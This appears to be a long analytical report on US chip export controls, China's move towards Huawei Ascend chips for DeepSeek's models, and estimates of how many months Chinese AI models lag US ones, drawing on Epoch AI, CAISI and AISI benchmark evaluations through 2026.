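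R1 could be followed by both tighter and looser export controls because it supported two opposite views of what American chips do for China. Warren, Hawley and Moolenaar thought China could build strong models because it had American chips, so Washington should withhold more of them. Sacks and Lutnick thought Chinese developers would build strong models anyway, and that Washington should make sure they used American hardware. R1 is consistent with both views because DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips, but ones that Nvidia had weakened. Lutnick argued for the first view in January 2025 and the second in July.

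Relations with Beijing explain the timing of the reversals better than DeepSeek does. The administration restricted the H20 as tariffs were peaking, and allowed sales again when the US needed Chinese magnets. Trump approved the H200 less than six weeks after he and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in South Korea. Nvidia announced the return of the H20 in July 2025, three days after Moonshot released Kimi K2, a leading open-weight model. That would have been an odd time to relax controls if strong Chinese models had been driving policy.

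That pattern is based on three decisions, and officials may have had reasons they did not give. Nvidia's lobbying is especially hard to separate from trade policy, because Huang met Trump shortly before the H20's return and was making the same argument as Sacks. But the April restriction came within days of the dinner at Mar-a-Lago, so Nvidia did not always get what it wanted.

By July 2026 the debate in Washington had widened from chips to AI models. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described three unresolved questions: how tightly to control access to the best US models, whether to restrict open-weight Chinese models in the US, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on."

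## China's shift towards its own AI chips

The US allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China in July 2025 and the H200 that December, and the officials who did so expected China to buy them. Chinese companies were keen to, but their government kept most of the chips out. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

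Beijing was steering companies towards Chinese chips well before DeepSeek released R1. After the release, officials pushed much harder, and DeepSeek began to move its own work onto Huawei's hardware.

### Steps that began before R1

China's Five-Year Plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 made technological self-reliance a national priority, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. The state began funding chips in 2014, and the chipmaker SMIC began 7-nanometre production in 2021.

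Huawei had also stockpiled parts for its Ascend AI chips. According to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief, it used shell companies to get TSMC to make about 2 million chiplets, pieces of silicon that are combined into one processor. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, contains two chiplets, so the stockpile was enough for up to a million chips that SMIC did not have to make.

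Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were advising companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 and choose Chinese chips instead. The advice was not binding, and Chinese companies ordered very large numbers of H20s in early 2025.

At Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that he now worried less about making advanced chips in China. Ren said he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards a goal of over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Martijn Rasser told The Cipher Brief that the goal was "not credible" for the chips that train AI, but might be achievable for older kinds.

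### Turning away the H20 and H200

Within weeks of the H20's return, Beijing went from giving advice to obstructing sales. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. By around August, officials had effectively halted sales, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

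The Wall Street Journal linked the halt to Howard Lutnick's remark that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Journal's report, says that senior officials, including Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, found the remark insulting and that regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Ding also reportedly warned large AI users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor. These accounts come from unnamed people, but the timing fits, since Lutnick spoke in mid-July, when R1 was already six months old.

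Beijing acted even faster on the H200. On 13 January 2026, the day BIS issued its rule allowing sales, Chinese officials called in technology companies and warned them not to buy the chip unless they had to. That week, customs officers told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. "It is basically a ban for now," a source told Reuters. Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, at about $27,000 each.

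Nobody outside the Chinese government knew whether it wanted to protect domestic chipmakers or gain leverage in trade talks. Either way, refusing the chips had a serious downside. Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis estimated that about 60% of China's leading AI models depended on Nvidia hardware, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026).

Beijing then relented a little. In July, analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" by allowing limited purchases. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August under import licences granted case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Washington had reportedly licensed each company to buy up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

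### DeepSeek's training on Huawei chips

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success. According to the newspaper's sources, DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on them, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, while keeping Huawei's to run the model. The problems delayed a release planned for May. DeepSeek has not confirmed this account.

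That same month, DeepSeek said it had designed the eight-bit number format in its V3.1 model for Chinese chips that would soon come out. It didn't name a manufacturer. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which followed in 2026, was the only Chinese AI processor that supported this kind of eight-bit arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The smaller version, V4-Flash, has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. Huawei announced the same day that its Ascend chips could run both models. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), on a local government website, called the release a symbolic break from reliance on Nvidia.

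DeepSeek's own claims were much narrower. Its English announcement, DeepSeek (2026), mentioned neither Huawei nor the chips it had trained V4 on, and Gizchina noted that the company had not disclosed those chips. The technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports that DeepSeek tested one method of coordinating the model's experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. With this method, the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with a strong alternative. This result doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips.

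According to Chow and Chen, DeepSeek said its shortage of computing power for V4-Pro would last until Huawei shipped large numbers of 950PR systems, so it clearly planned to use Huawei chips to serve customers. Tom's Hardware overstated this by claiming that DeepSeek's own infrastructure already ran on them, because the company was still waiting for most of the chips it needed.

US officials alleged that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells. The model's published size shows that it could have managed without them. Under the formula that reproduces V3's compute, pre-training V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens took:

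6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

That is about three times V3's total. V4-Flash, trained on 32 trillion tokens, adds about 2.5 × 10^24. At the rate DeepSeek achieved on H800s with V3, the two models would need about 10 million GPU-hours, or six weeks on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had. The calculation covers only the final training runs, and we can't tell from it which chips DeepSeek used, but V4 alone is not evidence of smuggling.

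In June 2026 the Shenzhen city government said a Huawei-led team had post-trained all of V4-Pro's parameters on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). DeepSeek did not do this work. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on post-training the V4 family with Ascend chips, followed in July. Post-training is the cheaper phase, and *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole.

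DeepSeek's V5 model may be the first real test of this shift. On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily cited industry sources as saying that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the Ascend 950. The plan is known from press reports, but Liang Wenfeng's remarks to investors support it. *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (The Standard, 2026), citing The Information, reports that he called training on domestic chips one of DeepSeek's biggest strategic bets and expected Huawei to deliver the hardware between late 2026 and early 2027.

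### Moving from CUDA to CANN

DeepSeek's engineers can't simply copy their programs from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Each basic operation in a model, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, needs a small program, called a kernel, written for the chip. Nvidia supplies thousands of kernels through its CUDA software, along with tools for writing more and for moving data between chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has its own kernels, compiler and communication library. DeepSeek wrote part of its training code for V3 in PTX, which works only on Nvidia's chips, so Huawei's chips needed a new version of that part.

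DeepSeek wrote most of V4's special kernels in TileLang, a programming language that can target several makes of chip. An engineer describes the calculation once, and a compiler produces the code for a particular chip. DeepSeek also checked that the results matched those of hand-written CUDA kernels bit for bit. Tiny numerical differences can build up over a long training run and become very hard to trace.

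In September 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei had given "full support" to developing these tools for Ascend, and that the two companies had worked on a system of 128 Ascend 950s. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) noted that TileLang still supports CUDA and that Huawei had not displaced Nvidia's platform. The kernel DeepSeek released for coordinating V4's experts is the CUDA version.

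The slow links that hampered DeepSeek on the H800 should matter less on Huawei's new chips. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro's experts can exchange data without delaying the calculation if a chip has one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. Huawei claims 2,000 gigabytes per second for the 950DT, which it designed for training. That would be enough for about 12,000 trillion operations per second, nearly seven times the peak Huawei claims for the 950PR.

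Software is probably still a problem for developers who get less help from Huawei than DeepSeek does. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, rewrites large parts of the original and matches the CUDA version's features only partly, depending on the release.

### Huawei's output in H100 equivalents

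Huawei expects to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and about half should be Ascend 950s, according to the Journal's sources. Its 2025 output would then be roughly 750,000 chips, nearly four times Lutnick's estimate of 200,000. The TSMC chiplets could explain part of the difference if Lutnick counted only what China could make itself.

Estimates of how these chips compare with Nvidia's vary a lot. The Standard reports that mainland media calculated that 30,000 H100s could do the same training work as 30,000 Ascend 950s or 60,000 910Cs. DeepSeek's researchers earlier put the 910C at 60% of an H100. On paper, the 950PR has only 45% of the H100's TPP. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, gives its claimed peak as 1,784 trillion four-bit operations per second, which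 works out to a TPP of 7,136. The table uses the full range of estimates and assumes that Huawei's other chips are all 910Cs.

| Chips | Number | H100s per chip | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950, planned for 2026 | 750,000 | 0.45–1 | 340,000–750,000 |
| Huawei's other AI chips, 2026 | 750,000 | 0.5–0.6 | 375,000–450,000 |
| Huawei's total, 2026 | 1.5 million | | 0.7–1.2 million |
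| H200s held in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 1 | 600,000 |
| H200s ordered by January 2026 | Over 2 million | 1 | Over 2 million |

The H200s in Hong Kong therefore have at least half the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei plans to make in 2026. Nvidia's total output is far larger than Huawei's. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors for the year, roughly a seventh of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in April. Prices differ too much for revenue to be an exact measure of computing power, but the research firm Bernstein also estimated that China had only 14% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025.

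SMIC's output limits how many processors Huawei can make. According to the Journal, China produced about 30,000 wafers of advanced chips a month in 2025, and its chipmakers aim to produce more than 500,000 a month by 2030. A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips at once. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC also gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, has started producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only about a fifth of its output is usable, according to an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times. Huawei designs its own high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend 950 but still needs factories to make it.

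In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, to early 2027. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted that the company admitted it could not meet demand. Huawei also cut the largest planned cluster of Ascend 960s from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts cited in SETN's *中國輝達？*, a Taiwanese news report, saw this as a sign that Huawei was short of memory and factory capacity.

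### A new competitor or a shortage of chips

People who think the controls created a competitor can point to Huawei's sales. Huawei had a fifth of China's market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to the broker Everbright Securities. UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. DeepSeek's work on Huawei's CANN software should also make it easier for other Chinese developers to leave Nvidia. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia predicted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the shift would become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software worked well together.

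But if Beijing keeps Nvidia out, Chinese companies will dominate their home market however few chips they make, so a large market share doesn't mean a large supply. Huawei is a strong competitor in that protected market but so far hardly competes abroad. It can offer only small test quantities to a few countries, according to *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*, an article by 田 in a Taiwanese magazine.

The evidence of a shortage is stronger. The price of the 950PR rose by about 20% as orders poured in, and DeepSeek had to limit access to its best model. Liang told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind American ones, and that the hardware and software were good enough. He thought the only remaining problem was that factories could not make enough chips. He had reason to reassure investors about Huawei, but no reason to exaggerate the shortage.

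US controls are only partly responsible for China's limited supply of AI chips. Restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory hold down Huawei's output, and Washington still bars the sale of Blackwells. But since January 2026, Beijing has kept out hundreds of thousands of H200s that Chinese companies wanted. This counts against Jensen Huang and David Sacks's hope that selling American chips would keep China from building up Huawei. Huang could reply that the earlier bans had already convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on American suppliers, though Beijing's push for self-reliance is older than the bans.

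Liang expects the shortage to ease in about five years. Analysts quoted by the Journal think China will need at least ten to match today's extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines. Both could be right, because China could make enough chips for its own companies even if its best chips remain well behind Nvidia's.

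## Measurements of the gap from 2023 to late 2026

The release of R1 in January 2025 did not lastingly shorten the lag between US and Chinese models. In most independent tests, Chinese models were four to nine months behind in 2025 and 2026, about as far as before R1. The smaller estimates usually come from tests that a company chose itself, or from percentages that are hard to convert into time.

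### The lag at R1, worked by hand

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, it took the score of the best available Chinese model on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculated how long ago the leading US model had reached that level, counting scores within one point as equal. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when DeepSeek's V2 scored 125.5 against GPT-4's 125.8.

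In the edition of the table that ends in December 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, scores 135.3. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.3. The lag was therefore 130 days, or 4.3 months.

R1 scored below the full o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December 2024 with a score of 142.3. DeepSeek's updated R1 of 28 May 2025 came within a point of o1, at 141.8. Alibaba passed o1 in late July, narrowly with a coding model and then clearly with a Qwen3 reasoning model that scored 145.3. So Chinese companies took nearly six months to roughly match o1 and more than seven and a half to overtake it.

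The table repeats the calculation for other US models. The last two rows use a later edition of Epoch AI's index, which runs to May 2026.

| US model | Released | Chinese model that matched or passed it | Released | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 4.2 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 |
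| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 | July 2025 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3 | July 2025 | 4.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8.4 |

R1 has one of the shortest lags in the series, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had matched GPT-4o about as quickly four months before R1, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. The four lags after R1 average a little over seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average for the whole period. The big change in the series came in 2024, when Chinese companies went from more than a year behind to a few months behind.

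These lags are approximate. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for R1 runs from 136.9 to 141.2, which overlaps the ranges of both o1-preview and o1. If R1 was as good as o1, its lag was six and a half weeks. The score for V3 also changed between editions. The earlier table pooled the original V3 with a stronger update from March 2025 and gave both 136.5, which would mean that V3 had already passed o1-preview in December 2024. The later table scores them separately and gives the original V3 133.1, below o1-preview.

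The lag also depends on the starting date. Taken literally, Epoch AI's rule counts from the last day on which the leading US model was no better than the Chinese one. For R1 that was the day before o1 came out, which would again give a lag of about six and a half weeks. The published minimum of four months instead fits a count from one release to the next, as in the table.

### The gap in index points

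Comparing Epoch AI's scores on a single date also shows how far apart the best US and Chinese models were at the time. The gap widens when a US company releases a stronger model and narrows when a Chinese company does.

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.3 | R1, 139.3 | 3.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3, 146.8 | R1, 139.3 | 7.4 |
| 25 July 2025 | o3-pro, 148.8 | Qwen3, 145.3 | 3.5 |
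| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 |

The gap was at one of its narrowest points on the day R1 was released. R1 was still the best Chinese model on the index three months later, when OpenAI released o3 and the gap more than doubled. China appeared to have nearly caught up when the gap was measured in January or July 2025, and to be falling behind when it was measured in April or November.

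According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. One point therefore equals a little under a month of US progress. R1's three-point gap comes to two and a half months, and an eight-point gap to nearly seven.

Epoch AI also found an average gap of eight points between the best open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026, with a range of 7 to 11 points. It put the lag at four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this should be close to the gap between the two countries, but four months seems hard to reconcile with seven months.

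Most of the difference comes from the test used to decide when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated its index on many random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous standard. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

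Epoch AI's earlier study of open models, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months, so the gap seems to have grown slightly. Epoch AI also said its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading US companies do not always release their best models.

### CAISI's first tests of DeepSeek

CAISI, the US government's testing body, first evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It compared R1, its May update and the newer V3.1 with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks.

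Lutnick cited the evaluation to claim that American AI "dominates", but by then DeepSeek was not the strongest Chinese developer. On Epoch AI's index, V3.1 scored 138.5, slightly below the original R1 and nearly seven points below Alibaba's Qwen3. The evaluation was sound evidence that DeepSeek had slipped, but weaker evidence about Chinese AI as a whole.

CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and found it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading US models. It saw this as a sign that more Chinese companies were building strong models. That may be the more lasting change since R1. Alibaba and Moonshot each closed two of the four lags in the first table that ended after R1's release.

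### CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, the larger version of its V4 model, in April 2026. A week later, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation that put it about eight months behind the US frontier. In DeepSeek's published benchmark results, V4 Pro looked about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months before it.

CAISI did not simply average the scores. It borrowed a method from school examinations, called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the students are AI models and each benchmark task is a question:

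chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. When models take the same tasks, solving a hard one raises a model's estimated ability no more than solving an easy one, apart from the weight CAISI gives each benchmark. Difficulty matters when models take different tasks, because the same success rate on harder tasks implies a higher ability.

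CAISI then put the models' abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times higher. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months because V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

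V4 Pro took nine of the benchmarks, and CAISI's results vary greatly between them.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, software (unpublished) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience, science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
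| GPQA Diamond, science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro matches or comes close to Opus 4.6 on the last six benchmarks, as DeepSeek's own figures suggested, but is 14 to 17 points behind on the first three. Developers had little or no chance to train on the tasks in two of those three. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its ARC-AGI-2 tasks private, apart from limited exposure to outside companies whose models it tests. The third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges that CAISI chose from a platform run by Arizona State University. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of them and estimated its results on the rest.

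The pattern fits Epoch AI's warning that open models do better on public tests. A developer can tune a model to a well-known benchmark without cheating, by training on similar problems, and the score then overstates how well the model does elsewhere. But the public mathematics tests are also too easy to show whether one model is much better than the others, since all three score between 92% and 100%.

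### Objections to the eight months

Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular Hacker News thread in which developers called the evaluation "a hit piece" and objected to the choice of held-out benchmarks. Other users posted examples of V4 Pro solving advanced academic problems at a fraction of the usual cost.

CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which counters the charge that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad. It also checked that it was running V4 Pro properly by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond.

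The weighting is more open to criticism. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so each of those results counts for a fifth of V4 Pro's ability estimate, while the three mathematics tests share a fifth. PortBench, one of two software benchmarks, counts for a tenth. These three results are V4 Pro's worst, and together they carry half the total weight. Someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics could use the same data to argue for a much shorter lag.

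Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, and CAISI belongs to a department whose secretary had publicly celebrated DeepSeek's weakness. V4 Pro's 17-point deficit to Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to dismiss because an independent foundation runs that test. DeepSeek's benchmarks implied a gap of two months, but the company itself had put V4 three to six months behind the best US models. The upper end of that range is only two months short of CAISI's estimate.

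CAISI also reported a result in DeepSeek's favour. In September 2025 it had found that one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026 it found that V4 Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that OpenAI had released five weeks earlier, was the only US model that came close to V4 Pro on both ability and price.

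CAISI's chart can also help show whether R1 changed the trend. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of notes by tomwong001, reads the chart by eye and puts R1 at about 150 points and V4 Pro at about 800. It describes the US and Chinese lines as rising at roughly the same rate, with China's starting six to nine months later. These estimates are crude, but if R1 had sped up China's catching up, the Chinese line should be steeper, and it isn't.

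### Hacking tests in Britain and the United States

Some evidence does point to a narrowing gap, and the best of it concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's equivalent of CAISI, published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its finding in the newsletter *Import AI 465* that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

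On AISI's 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Zhipu, came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), so it was 5 to 8.5 months behind, which is consistent with CAISI's result. The gap was slightly longer in AISI's simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long, multi-step attack.

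Narrow tests may understate the gap, since each isolates a skill that a model can learn from examples. A long attack requires the model to notice mistakes and change its plan. AISI found that the gap grew with the length of the task. Aigazine reports a similar pattern on Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind, and further behind on the harder problems.

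AISI's next test was much less favorable to a Chinese model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 to set a new high for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But it scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The most serious kind of success on the benchmark is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while leading US models did so in 20.

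CAISI cautioned that Kimi K3's hacking score has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores because it is based on fewer tasks covering fewer kinds of skill. US companies also train their models to refuse requests for exploit development, which leaves little for competitors to copy, so one would expect their lead over anyone who learns from their models to be largest there. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness, but this is conjecture.

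### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and their rivals

Kimi K3 looked far stronger on general tests, and for a few days it revived the argument that followed R1. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was nearly twice the size of V4 Pro. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted how often K3 beat each leading US model.

| US model | Developer | Benchmarks on which Kimi K3 did better |
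|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 30 of 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 19 of 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 12 of 35 |

Moonshot chose the benchmarks, as DeepSeek had for V4, so the counts probably overstate Kimi K3's performance. But Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same set of tests on every model, also ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No Chinese model on Epoch AI's index had ranked so high relative to the newest US models since R1.

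Alibaba soon claimed that its Qwen3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, was second only to Fable 5, according to NDTV. If both that claim and Moonshot's were right, Chinese companies would have been only weeks behind. But Alibaba had released only a preview of the model.

By late September the ranking on Artificial Analysis's index had changed again, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leading at 58. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi said that its new open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3, just ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 with 45 and Kimi K3 with 44. Xiaomi's model was nearly 12 points behind Anthropic's. This resembles the months after R1, when a Chinese model came close and a US company then moved ahead.

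These scores cannot be compared with earlier ones on the same index, because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of its tests with harder ones. In April, before the change, it gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54, ten points more than its much stronger successor later received.

### Why figures taken weeks apart disagree

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. These figures are especially easy to misread because they make it sound as though China had practically caught up. Researchers at Stanford University put the gap on Chatbot Arena at 2.7%, and in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese models at 3%.

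The Stanford figure corresponds to a lead of 39 points on a scale where the top models score about 1,450. Like chess ratings, Arena scores predict the outcome of a contest:

chance that voters prefer the US model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56%

Voters would therefore choose the Chinese model's answer about 44% of the time, a real but modest difference in what people like. Several models can answer most questions on the site well, so voters often judge style, and a model that is much better at long programming tasks gains little from that advantage.

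The 2.7% figure is almost meaningless because the zero on the Arena scale is arbitrary. If the site added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6% and voters' preferences would stay the same. Percentage gaps on other indexes have the same problem. Kimi K2.6 was 4.9% below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, and V4 Pro was 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's a day later. Yet the two Chinese models came out four days apart, and both matched GPT-5, which put them about eight months behind. A 3% gap would equal about four months of US progress on Epoch AI's index, while on Arena it would mean that voters preferred the higher-scoring model 56% of the time.

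The choice of tests has a similar effect. V4 Pro was two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported and eight months behind on a set that included unpublished ones. Neither result is dishonest, and the benchmarks DeepSeek reported are more relevant to a customer who needs a model for mathematics problems. But whether China has caught up is a question about general ability, and the unpublished tests are better evidence of that because nobody can prepare for them.

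A third source of disagreement is how to treat models that companies have built but not released. The 2026 forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* first put the gap at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 had edged past Claude Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's index. The two releases were actually 74 days apart. The post then noted that Anthropic was already running a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and that Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. It therefore estimated the true gap at about six months.

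The gap at R1's release also depends on whether o3 counts from its announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but did not release it until April 2025. If o3 counted from its announcement, the gap on the day of R1's release would have been 7.4 points instead of 3.0, and China would have taken 13 months to pass o3 instead of nine. The larger gap is probably an overstatement, because Epoch AI scored the April 2025 version of o3, which may have been better than the one OpenAI had in December. Outsiders can test only released models, so every published lag leaves out whatever US companies hold back. If those companies release their best models more slowly as the models become more dangerous, the measured lag will shrink even if the actual lag stays the same.

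The press often exaggerates how much the gap has narrowed by starting from too large a gap. After Kimi K3, DW wrote that China had gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind. No measurement since 2023 has put Chinese models five years behind. Five years is about how far SMIC trailed TSMC in making chips, which is a separate gap.

### What US and Chinese companies spend on computing power

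The lag has stayed roughly steady although US companies have far more computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. But MiniMax and Zhipu are fairly small, and Alibaba and ByteDance have much larger budgets, so the comparison applies to Chinese start-ups rather than to China as a whole.

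The estimates below for the training of individual models come from the two editions of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI calls its estimates speculative for GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The other estimates are firmer.

| Model | Released | Index score | Training compute (10^24 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 4 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 | 380 |
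| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 500 |
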